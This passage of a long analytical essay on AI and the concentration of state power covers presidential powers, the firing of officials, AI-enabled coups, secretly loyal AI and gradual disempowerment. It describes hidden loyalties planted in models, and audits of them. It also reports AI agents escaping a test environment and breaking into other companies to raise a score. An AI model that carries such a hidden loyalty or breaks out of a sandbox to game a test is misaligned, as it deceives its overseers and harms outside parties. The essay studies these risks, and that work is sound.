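Rozenshtein also overstates how readily courts defer to presidents. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Rozenshtein cites the tariffs Donald Trump imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act as a current use of emergency power. But after Rozenshtein's lecture, the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) that the act does not authorise tariffs.

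Emergency measures that consisted mostly of secret monitoring would be much harder to challenge in court than a tariff. Steel companies and importers knew what the government had done to them, but people under secret surveillance usually don't. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications.

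### Enforcing every law

No government has had enough inspectors, police and prosecutors to pursue every violation of its laws. Officials have to choose which ones to pursue, and this leaves room for mercy and common sense. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should not normally review an agency's decision not to pursue a violation, partly because agencies have to allocate scarce resources.

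Rozenshtein asks what happens when enforcement resources are no longer scarce. The Constitution tells the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed", and a president could say that enforcing everything is a thorough way of doing this, or even that the clause requires it. Rozenshtein imagines a system at the Department of Homeland Security that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and issues an enforcement order against each one. Treating all violators alike could satisfy the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and the system might make fewer mistakes than human officers.

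But Congress set many penalties on the assumption that few violators would be caught. Suppose a law requires employers to file a safety form, 100,000 fail to do so each year, and inspectors catch 1 percent of them. Congress wants each missed form to cost an employer $100 on average, so it sets the fine at $10,000. Now suppose an agency begins to compare its records automatically and catches 98 percent.

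| Situation | Violators | Share caught | Fine | Total fines |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before automation | 100,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $10 million |
| After, with no change in behaviour | 100,000 | 98% | $10,000 | $980 million |
| After, if nine in ten violators start to comply | 10,000 | 98% | $10,000 | $98 million |
| After, if Congress lowers the fine | 100,000 | 98% | $102 | $10 million |

The average cost of missing a form rises from $100 to $9,800, even though Congress has not changed the law. Better compliance would lower total fines, but the number of violators would have to fall by about 99 percent to bring the total back to $10 million.

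The last row is arguably fairer than the first, because everyone who breaks the rule pays a small fine instead of one person in a hundred paying a huge one. But Congress would have to pass a new law to lower the fines, and a president who wanted to keep them high could veto it.

Rozenshtein moves too quickly from detecting violations to punishing them. People can contest an accusation, and hearings take time. American immigration courts already had a backlog of more than three million cases in 2025. A system that found every visa overstay would mostly add to the backlog, unless the government also automated the judging or restricted the right to a hearing. Full enforcement is more plausible for small fines that most people pay without contesting them.

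A president would gain more from detecting every violation and choosing which to prosecute than from enforcing every law, which would mean punishing his own supporters. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), a case about firing officials, Justice Neil Gorsuch cited an estimate from the 1990s that the government could enforce more than 300,000 federal regulations through criminal charges. With that many rules, a complete record of violations would probably include something on almost everyone. An administration could then prosecute its critics for violations they had actually committed.

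The law on selective prosecution would do little to help those critics. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government had prosecuted only those men who refused to register for the draft and either reported themselves or were reported by others. Many of them were vocal opponents of the draft. The Supreme Court allowed the prosecutions because the defendants had not shown that the government chose them for their protests. Existing doctrine therefore permits selective enforcement more clearly than it permits or requires full enforcement.

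### Secret systems that nobody can explain

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes the third mechanism in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. National-security decisions are already a black box to most people because the government classifies them. AI adds a second box inside the first, since users and even programmers usually can't tell how a system reached its answer. A senator with a security clearance might get access to a classified programme and find that the officials running it can't explain its decisions.

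Military and intelligence operations used to need many people, which slowed them down and meant that someone could be questioned afterwards. Rozenshtein thinks AI will remove these limits and that the law will do little to replace them. Courts treat many military judgments as political questions that they should not decide. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court, and Congress depends on the executive for classified information.

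He imagines a foreign AI probing the control systems of the eastern power grid at 3:47 a.m. In under a second, an American military AI chooses to counterattack, using authority that officials delegated in advance. Within three minutes it has knocked out foreign air defences. A duty officer hears about it at 3:51, the president at breakfast, and the leaders of Congress from the news later that day.

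This story doesn't quite support his thesis, because the president has lost control too. The operation would increase presidential power only if the president had decided beforehand what the system could do. But then there would be rules to inspect before the attack, when there would be no need to hurry. Oversight would have to come earlier, which is difficult but possible.

Deeks is more hopeful than Rozenshtein for roughly this reason. She wants lawyers inside the executive branch to help decide whether an agency should use an algorithm and what data it should rely on. She also looks to allies, state governments and technology companies, which can bargain with the government because it needs their cooperation. She accepts that no single check will be enough. Government lawyers may be the most useful check, since they can see classified plans before anyone carries them out, but they can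 refuse to approve a plan only if the president can't easily replace them.

### Whom the president can fire

The unitary executive is the theory that the president must control all executive power, including the power to remove officials. It rests on the first sentence of Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. The Constitution explains how to appoint officials, but the only removal process it describes is impeachment. Congress debated this gap in 1789 and passed laws implying that the president could remove department heads on his own.

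In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court upheld Woodrow Wilson's firing of the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate consent that a statute required. The Court reasoned that a president can't execute the laws alone, so he must be able to remove the people who execute them for him.

Nine years later, the Court limited this rule. Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court unanimously held that Congress could protect commissioners this way, because their work was partly legislative and partly judicial. It also observed that officials are unlikely to stay independent of someone who can fire them at will. Congress later created many more independent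 agencies.

*Morrison v. Olson* (1988) extended the protection to a prosecutor who investigated senior executive officials. The Court now asked whether a limit on removal would keep the president from doing his job, and decided that this one would not. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented alone, arguing that the president must control all prosecution because it is an executive power. By 2020 a majority largely agreed with him. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, the Court said the president may generally remove executive officials at will, and that Congress could not protect an agency's single director from removal. Multi-member bodies like the FTC remained an exception.

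In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying that keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3, overruling what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president must be able to fire FTC members at will because the agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, enforces them and brings lawsuits. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that Congress and presidents had long agreed to keep some decisions at a distance from party politics.

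The justices also disagreed about what the founders intended. Madison told Congress in 1789 that the lowest officials should depend on the president and the president on the community. But he saw strong reasons why the comptroller of the Treasury, whose work resembled a judge's, should not serve at the president's pleasure. Roberts replied that Madison's proposal still let the president remove the comptroller. Hamilton wrote in *Federalist* 77 that the Senate's consent would be necessary to "displace" officials, though Roberts thought "displace" might mean "replace." There seems to be good evidence that the founders wanted presidents to control department heads, but it is much less clear that they meant to forbid every exception.

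In that ruling, the Court did not decide whether Congress may protect members of the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, or judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court from removal. On the same day, it refused by five votes to four to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, explains that the president had not given Cook the notice of the reason and the chance to respond that the Federal Reserve Act requires.

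Other agencies have less protection. In October 2026 the Court declined to hear a similar case from Gwynne Wilcox, a former member of the National Labor Relations Board. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* concludes that *Slaughter* now clearly covers that board. The Court's refusal set no national precedent, but it left in place an appeals court ruling that Congress cannot protect the board's members from removal.

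The biggest open question concerns ordinary civil servants. Government Executive (2026) reports that the administration has invoked Article II to dismiss hundreds of Justice Department employees, including immigration judges and staff who had worked on investigations of Trump. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, accepted the argument for immigration judges and other "inferior officers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). The full appeals court agreed to review that decision, and in late October Ricketts (*Quick Take*, 2026) expected it to hear arguments within two months.

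Members of Congress have told the court that *Slaughter* concerned only the most senior officers and does not decide this case, according to *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*, from Senator Van Hollen's office. That is a fair reading of the decision. But the administration also issued a rule in 2026 that exempts tens of thousands more posts from the usual job protections, so it may not need to win the case to make many employees easier to fire.

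### An opinion on every decision

Even a president who could fire anyone would not know whom to fire, because he can't follow what millions of employees in some 400 agencies are doing. They can also delay his orders or misread them. Truman predicted that Eisenhower, who was used to the army, would give orders from the White House and find that nothing happened.

Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism would solve this problem for the president. The White House would train a model on his speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would run every memo and recommendation through it. When an environmental official drafted a rule on wetlands, the model would check it against the president's energy policy, even if the president had never thought about wetlands. Occasionally, staff would show him a few of the model's decisions and correct the model where he disagreed. Rozenshtein argues that existing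 law permits this, because the Supreme Court wants executive officials to answer to the president and federal employees have little privacy in their work messages.

Rozenshtein's evidence that this has begun comes from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. In January 2025, federal employees received an email titled "Fork in the Road" inviting them to resign in exchange for several months' pay. Rozenshtein says that DOGE used Llama 2, an AI model from Meta, to classify the replies. He says it later asked employees to list what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was critical. NBC News reported in February 2025 that unnamed sources expected this second use, which is weaker evidence than a record of it happening.

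Rozenshtein then infers that a system able to judge whether work is critical could also judge loyalty. The technology surely could, but that doesn't show that anyone has used it that way. The closest public evidence is a Reuters report from April 2025. Unnamed sources said that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that DOGE was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but this denial did not settle whether anyone was monitoring the messages.

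DOGE's work at the Department of Veterans Affairs is better documented. ProPublica obtained the code that an engineer there wrote to choose contracts for cancellation, and reported in June 2025 that the code examined only the opening part of each contract. The AI also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Gemini, Google's AI model, to draft regulations. These reports describe AI that sorts, recommends or drafts for officials, not a model of the president's preferences used across the whole government.

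Such a model would also be a poor means of presidential control. Suppose it makes a million decisions a year, and the president would reject 1 percent of them (10,000). If he reviews a random sample of 100, there is a 37 percent chance that it will include none of the decisions he would reject. The people who choose the training data and the sample would then have a great deal of power that the president could not easily see.

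Agencies must also follow statutes and give reasons for their rules, and courts can strike down a rule whose only justification is that the president would probably like it. This protection is weaker for decisions that rarely reach court, such as whom to investigate first.

### Energy and friction

Hamilton thought a weak executive endangered liberty. In *Federalist* 70 he argued that one person can act faster and more secretly than a committee, and that a country needs these qualities to defend itself and apply its laws steadily. He also argued that a single executive is easier to hold responsible, because when several people share power, each can blame the others and the public can't tell who deserves punishment.

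The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this argument in *Slaughter*. If officials answer to the president, Roberts wrote, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Nobody elected the civil servants who delay a policy that voters chose, and a president who can't make them carry it out can't keep his promises. Roberts added that agencies which escape the president's control often fall under Congress's influence. He quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who is now a justice and joined the dissent. On this view, AI that applied the president's programme consistently would give elections more influence over what the government does.

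But a president can't learn what voters think about wetlands from an election every four years, and a president in his second term will never face voters again. AI could also weaken the responsibility that Hamilton valued by letting a president take credit for the model's popular decisions and say he had never seen the unpopular ones.

Rozenshtein replies that the friction that defenders of presidential control want to remove may protect people from tyranny. He means the slack in a large bureaucracy, the independence of its professionals and the willingness of its experts to disagree. Friction can also obstruct good policies, but when a slow agency blocks one, voters can try again at the next election. If an agency quickly helps a president prosecute his opponents, the next election may not be fair. The case for friction is therefore strongest in policing, prosecution and the armed forces,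 and weak in a passport office.

*Slaughter* may also reduce friction by weakening protection for whistleblowers. National Law Review's *At-Will Agencies, Vulnerable Insiders* notes that the Merit Systems Protection Board hears cases from whistleblowers who say their agencies punished them. If the president can fire the board's members at will, they may hesitate to rule against his officials.

Hamilton also assumed that other branches would keep the powers to make law and to judge. Gorsuch agreed with the majority in *Slaughter* but warned that Congress had given the independent agencies much of both. With those agencies now under the president, he wrote, a business that the White House disliked might survive one agency's investigation only to face a second agency's new rule and a third agency's in-house trial. He quoted Madison's definition of tyranny to describe the risk, and he doubted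 that Congress could easily take the powers back, because the president could veto a bill to do so. Today an administration that wanted to use these agencies together would still have to coordinate thousands of people, and AI that applied the president's preferences in every agency would make that much easier.

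## How could a small group use AI to seize the state?

Rozenshtein's president gains power by stretching the law and still has to win elections. Someone who stages a coup takes over the state illegally and dares others to resist. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even failed coups have been rare in mature democracies. Soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to be loyal too.

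Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this protection. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by a small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters. The researchers worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of companies that build the most advanced AI.

### Doing without supporters

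Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and has to keep enough of them on his side. Forethought describes three conditions that could free him from depending on them: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

An AI workforce loyal only to a leader would replace the people who used to carry out his orders. He could later replace his allies in the same way, so a general who helps him seize power may be making himself unnecessary.

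A secret loyalty is an AI's hidden disposition to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. It would let a person with no lawful authority over an army, such as the head of an AI company, gain control of it while the generals believed that the machines obeyed them. Unlike a single human spy, a few compromised AI systems could pass their loyalty on to a whole workforce descended from them.

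Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the AI that is best at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuading. They no longer need human experts, and their opponents have nothing as good. Forethought estimates that AI companies could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level AI by 2030 if it used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. A copy that never stops works 8,760 hours a year, about five times as long as a full-time employee, so the copies would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Matching the brain's efficiency is a large assumption, but even a thousandth of the lower figure would equal 5 million workers, more than the federal government employs.

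Each condition also makes the others easier to achieve. A company head whose research AIs obeyed only him could order them to make later systems secretly loyal to him, and no human employee would have to know. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI adviser could ask it how to get systems loyal to him into the army. And an AI with a secret loyalty could help the person it served fully while doing worse work for everyone else, which would in effect give that person exclusive access to its full abilities.

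Singular loyalty, exclusive access and secret loyalty are not equally dangerous. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson said that singular loyalty in the armed forces could be enough for a head of state to seize power, and that he can publicly demand it as his right. Davidson found it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough without loyal machines in the army or government. He also thought a company would struggle to get away with building a secret loyalty into its AI, because today's models are unreliable and someone might expose it years later with a better test.

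### Two instructions and no rule between them

In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension is rising between a country and a rival power, and military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots must obey him as commander-in-chief, and everyone rushes for fear of falling behind. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but give them no clear guidance on which to follow when the two conflict.

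Suppose this president then loses an important vote and orders the robots to clear the legislature. He claims that its members are helping the enemy and that an emergency statute lets him remove them. No court has ruled on the claim. The robots' training will determine whether they obey, but nobody chose that outcome and perhaps nobody tested for it. If they refuse, the president can have another AI rewrite the order with better legal arguments and try again.

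American enlisted recruits swear to defend the Constitution and to obey the president. Military law resolves conflicts between the two by requiring them to obey only lawful orders, and a court can punish them for carrying out a plainly criminal one. Today's military AI has no such rule because its human operators are responsible for keeping its instructions legal. If robots replace the operators, that responsibility disappears unless someone builds it into the robots. Davidson thinks current law might allow robots that simply obey the president, although he considers such an army contrary to the intent of the Constitution.

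The obvious fix is to train the robots to put the law first, but this is hard when lawyers disagree about what the law requires. Training them to do nothing whenever authority is in dispute would favour whoever moved first. Davidson points out that if 10 percent of an army were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 percent stood still in a crisis, the 10 percent would win.

### What would have to be true

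Forethought assumes that AI will outperform the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power. Singular or secret loyalty matters only if governments and armies have also handed over a great deal of work to AI. Exclusive access is dangerous even without this, because a group with good enough AI might hack an army's systems or secretly build weapons. Forethought does not assume that only one company leads the field, or that anyone knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

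The assumption about hacking has the strongest support from the events of 2026. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Military networks are presumably harder to break into than those of technology firms. The agents also acted on their own initiative, so a group that used such a system for a coup might not be able to control it.

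AI is also common in government offices. *AI Integrity*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports that more than 60 percent of federal employees use it every day. But an official who uses AI can still refuse an order, so this figure is stronger evidence that governments will adopt AI quickly than that they will do without people.

The assumption about soldiers has the least support so far, since no army can yet operate without people. AI may also develop skill at political strategy later than other skills. Davidson notes that an AI can practise coding and mathematics against quick automatic checks, while a political plan may take years to succeed or fail.

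### Looking for hidden loyalties

Researchers can test ways to detect secret loyalties on models they know have them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who questioned small models detected nothing unless they already knew whom the loyalty served, and little even then. Checks of the training data did flag the loyalty.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 test models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including loyalty to particular countries or blocs. AI investigators did best with tools that examine a model from outside. This need not contradict Lamerton and Roger, because *AuditBench* compares tools with one another, and the best tool available may still miss a narrow loyalty that nobody has told the investigator to look for.

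*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, describes the nearest thing to a case of secret loyalty outside the laboratory. A leading model, already in public use, regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a widely used AI can favour one person, but not that anyone intended it to or that the model would have done anything else for him.

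Nobody has shown that an AI can secretly pursue someone's interests across many situations without being prompted to. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that current models lack the awareness and intelligence for this but may soon acquire them. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have structural advantages. That is plausible if the attacker is a foreign spy, because the company can inspect its own training data and the spy has to hide from the company. If the attacker is the head of the company, he may control that evidence, and outsiders would depend on his employees to reveal it.

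### The people inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the American government to help develop ways to slow AI development if this ever becomes necessary. A copy of the list of signatories from that day contains 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). By early August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

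The letter is weak evidence that employees would resist their leaders. It does not ask for a pause, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were also among the signers. Still, almost a quarter of the first-day signers withheld their names, so some may have thought signing even this mild request was risky.

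Another letter, signed by hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees, is closer to resistance. It objected to government pressure on AI companies to drop their limits on military uses, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Anthropic had rejected the government's terms, while Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept them. The employees wrote that officials were trying to make each company fear that the others would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Weingast's citizens also don't know where others stand, and a public list of names is a sensible way to address that problem.

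Employees must also be free to speak. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

These people are also automating their own work, which is the larger difficulty. "Pacing the Frontier", most of which thezvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, warns that AI could soon advance faster than anyone can understand or control. The Decoder reports that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research. If each person who knows a secret has a 2 percent chance of revealing it, the secret will almost certainly get out when 200 people know it, but has a 90 percent chance of staying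 secret when only five do. A company could reduce the number who know from 200 to five without firing anyone, by giving the sensitive work to AI.

Forethought therefore wants separate human teams to control different stages of AI development, even after AI could do all the work. This would slow a company down somewhat, and competition gives each company a reason not to do it.

### Why it might fail

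Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform society because organisations change slowly and are especially cautious where mistakes can kill people. Factories needed about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because they first had to reorganise their buildings and their work around it. If armies adopt AI as slowly, legislatures will have years to notice a robot army and make rules for it.

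Armies' slow adoption of AI is a good reason to doubt that the military scenario will happen soon. But a war could speed up adoption, and Forethought points out that plotters have taken countries with a few battalions when they kept the rest of the army from intervening. Slow adoption also gives less protection against exclusive access, since a group that keeps its best AI to itself doesn't need anyone else to adopt it.

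Rival developers might stop one another from seizing power. If several have AI of similar strength, they can inspect each other's systems and none can easily overpower the rest, though a company that automated its research first might pull ahead. An army that bought robots from several manufacturers would gain little protection if the manufacturers had all used the same company's AI to design them. Competition between companies also would not stop a president who required every supplier to make its robots obey him.

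*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that most powerful people would lose from someone else's coup and will try hard to prevent it. It also warns that stricter government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. Measures that guard only against technology executives might give the president control of their companies' best AI systems.

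A would-be ruler also has to trust his AI. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, suggested that this might deter a company head. An AI that could hide its loyalty to him from everyone else might also be hiding other goals from him, and even a 5 percent chance of this would be too great a risk for someone with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company might have private tests it trusted, and that a leader who had already accepted this risk by releasing the AI would see little extra risk in making it loyal to himself. He agreed that a cautious company would hesitate to rush its AI into the army. The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably strengthen Filan's point. But the public can't rely on this fear to prevent a coup, because a plotter who wrongly trusted his AI could still overthrow the government before losing control of the AI.

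Leaders could also remove the safeguards. Forethought accepts this but thinks some would survive because no leader can remove them alone. Its main example is a contract in which an AI company limits how the government may use its systems. The dispute over military AI shows how such a limit can fail, since a government that can't rewrite the contract by itself can still look for a company that will sign a different one. Forethought's stronger reply is that many people who would take power if it were easy will not plan for years to get it, so safeguards that merely make a coup difficult could prevent most attempts.

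Some people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, believe none of this would be enough. They argue that whoever controls the first such system will be able to defeat any opponent. If the head of a military research agency used it to seize power, the army could not capture his data centres and Congress could not make him give them up. Democracy would then survive only as long as he allowed it, even if the AI worked as intended.

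The main step in this argument, from having the best AI to being able to defeat everyone, leaves out time and other people. At first the controller would have only the machines that already existed, and his system would depend on other people for electricity, cooling and repairs. He would have to win them over or replace them before anyone cut the power. His system would also have to beat all the older AI in other hands, which might far outnumber it. Superhuman hacking and persuasion might get him through this period, but only if his lead was very large, which supporters of the argument assume. They do allow for exceptions if progress is slow and many people control AI at each stage, or if the AI refuses to help end democracy. Those exceptions cover most of what the two sides disagree about.

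They are right, however, that a person with such a lead could end self-government without using it. If Congress could meet only because he permitted it, citizens would already live under domination in Pettit's sense, however kindly he treated them.

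## Could people lose control of government without anyone seizing it?

In *Democracy in America* (1840), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville described how people could lose their freedom without anyone plotting a coup. Voters choose a government that manages more and more of their lives, until they can no longer govern themselves.

### Guardians instead of tyrants

Tocqueville imagined citizens who are roughly equal, busy with small pleasures, and strangers to everyone except their family and friends. Their government provides for their security, manages their main concerns and directs their industry through countless small, uniform rules. It seldom forces people to act but constantly stops them from acting. He compared this government to a parent who never wants their children to grow up.

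Elections continue under this system. Citizens briefly stop being dependent when they choose a master, then become dependent again, consoled that they chose him themselves. Tocqueville thought this was far better than a despot who answers to nobody. But he believed that people who manage nothing in daily life eventually lose the ability to judge who should run the country, so their votes become worth little.

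He thought "tyranny" was the wrong word for this, and Madison's definition supports him, because a separate legislature, president and judiciary could share the work of looking after everyone. Citizens would still lose their individual sovereignty. The woman with the back injury might receive her payments on time, along with a sensible treatment plan, training course and flat near the clinic, but none of these would have been her idea.

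Tocqueville argued that no ancient ruler had tried to govern in this much detail, partly because none had the information or the administrators. AI could supply both. But governments already provide far more than they did in 1840, and citizens have not obviously lost the habit of self-government. Denmark and Sweden have large welfare states and some of the highest voter turnouts in the world. They also have strong unions, local councils and voluntary associations. Tocqueville recommended local elected bodies and associations as remedies, along with a free press and independent courts.

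### A government that does not need its people

The government Tocqueville described still needed its citizens to work and pay taxes. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI ended that need. They argue that governments serve people partly because voters can remove them, and partly because governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. For example, the need for skilled workers and willing soldiers encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Fisher counts this dependence among his implicit guardrails.

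People could lose control of government without anyone intending harm. A company automates because its competitors have, an army because a rival country might, and a benefits office to save money. Each step makes the government depend a little less on citizens' cooperation. Politicians might still win elections and sign laws, but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

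Tocqueville feared that citizens would forget how to govern themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes citizens who may be alert, organised and angry, but have nothing the government needs that they could withhold. Local councils and associations would help much more with the first problem than with the second.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make the economic part of the argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments today gain from schools, roads and fair courts because productive people pay more tax. If AI can do most jobs more cheaply than people, companies stop hiring, and the government collects less from wages and more from companies that build or use AI. Educating a child then brings in no extra revenue, while a new power station for a data centre does. People without wages also find it harder to make demands, so the government can neglect them with little consequence.

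Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government and poorer citizens than expected. A rentier state, which lives mostly on income from such a resource, can pay its bills without a productive population. They think AI would be worse than oil, because oil runs out and still needs people to extract it and guard the wells.

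But Drago and Laine give two reasons why the powerful care about ordinary people: they produce revenue, and they can threaten the powerful's hold on office by voting or revolting. Automation removes the first reason directly. The argument therefore depends on whether votes can still threaten the powerful once labour has lost its value.

### What a strike would cost

Suppose a government collects $100 billion a month and has a reserve of $100 billion. If half of all workers go on strike, they earn nothing and pay no tax on wages, so the government loses half its revenue from wage taxes. All other taxes continue, and the government can use its reserve to cover the gap.

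| Share of revenue from wages | Monthly loss | How long the reserve lasts |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | $40 billion | 2.5 months |
| 50% | $25 billion | 4 months |
| 20% | $10 billion | 10 months |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | 40 months |

Few strikers could go 40 months without pay.

The first row understates what a strike can do today. A company without workers soon has no profits to tax, and a strike by nurses or train drivers also deprives a city of essential services. Automation would reduce this pressure too. The few workers left in the last row might include the technicians who keep the data centres running. They could cut off nearly all the government's income by walking out, but that power would belong to a few thousand people rather than to the public.

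State payments could even reverse the balance. Suppose the strikers in the last row and their families also receive $25 billion a month from the government because their wages no longer support them. If the government suspended the payments, it would save ten times what the strike costs it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution keeps people fed but also gives the government economic power over them.

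The United States still resembles the case in the table's first row. More than four-fifths of federal revenue in 2025 came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which fall mostly on wages. *Gradual Disempowerment* reports that labour's share of American output has been around 60 percent for over a century. The argument is therefore about a future economy, and the past stability of labour's share can't show whether AI will change it.

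### What oil money did to democracy

Oil offers the best evidence on what happens when governments don't have to tax their people. Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. As of that review, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had made a successful transition to democracy since 1960.

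The timing suggests that oil hinders democracy mainly through the income it gives rulers. From 1960 to 1979, authoritarian countries with oil were as likely to become democracies as those without it. After 1979, countries without oil were almost three times as likely to become democracies as those with it. Many governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies in the 1970s, so rulers received much more of the income.

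Ross also describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which a "taxation" treatment led them to monitor public officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not. This gives the theory some support, but the change was in citizens' behaviour rather than the government's. People who don't feel that the money is theirs may stop watching how officials spend it, which is closer to Tocqueville's worry than to Drago and Laine's.

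Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the whole pattern in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past over a long period. They found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarianism, and many of their tests suggested that it helped democracy.

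Ross replies that dictators may need years of high revenue to entrench themselves, so short-term changes reveal little. He adds that analyzing the years after 1980 separately reverses the result. Ross co-wrote that reanalysis, but a second team confirmed it. The evidence that oil has kept dictators in power since the 1970s seems fairly good.

However, an AI-governed United States would start as a democracy, and the evidence for a curse is much weaker in democracies. Ross finds that some studies show oil stabilising democracies, others show no such benefit, and a few show harm only where institutions are weak or the country is poor. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (2019), compared 12 countries that had oil shocks with similar countries that had not. Democracy usually suffered in the long run, but not where it had been strong beforehand.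 Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and likewise found that evidence of a curse appears if one ignores the democratic institutions a country already had.

Oil-dependent countries may not even need strong institutions to be democratic. Timor-Leste became a stable democracy despite being poor, newly independent and among the most oil-dependent countries in the world. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that politics in Guyana, which recently found enormous amounts of oil, has not changed as the theory predicts.

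A milder effect appears within democracies. All seven local studies that Ross reviews, two of them from the United States, found that windfalls help elected officials stay in office longer. This may be because voters reward officials who have more to spend, but incumbents who rarely lose have less reason to listen to voters.

Norway is the standard counterexample to the resource curse. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and it put the proceeds into a public fund that *The Intelligence Curse* values at more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, offers the less comforting explanation that Norway may not have relied on oil enough to suffer the curse. It gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, compared with roughly 70 percent in the Gulf states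 and 90 percent in Equatorial Guinea.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo counts against this explanation. Drago and Laine put mining at about a third of its state revenue, close to oil's share in Norway, yet it is one of the poorest countries in the world after decades of war and authoritarian rule. Institutions clearly matter a great deal at that level of dependence. But no strong, long-established democracy has yet drawn 90 percent of its revenue from a single source, and these writers expect AI to supply roughly that share.

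### Elections about handouts

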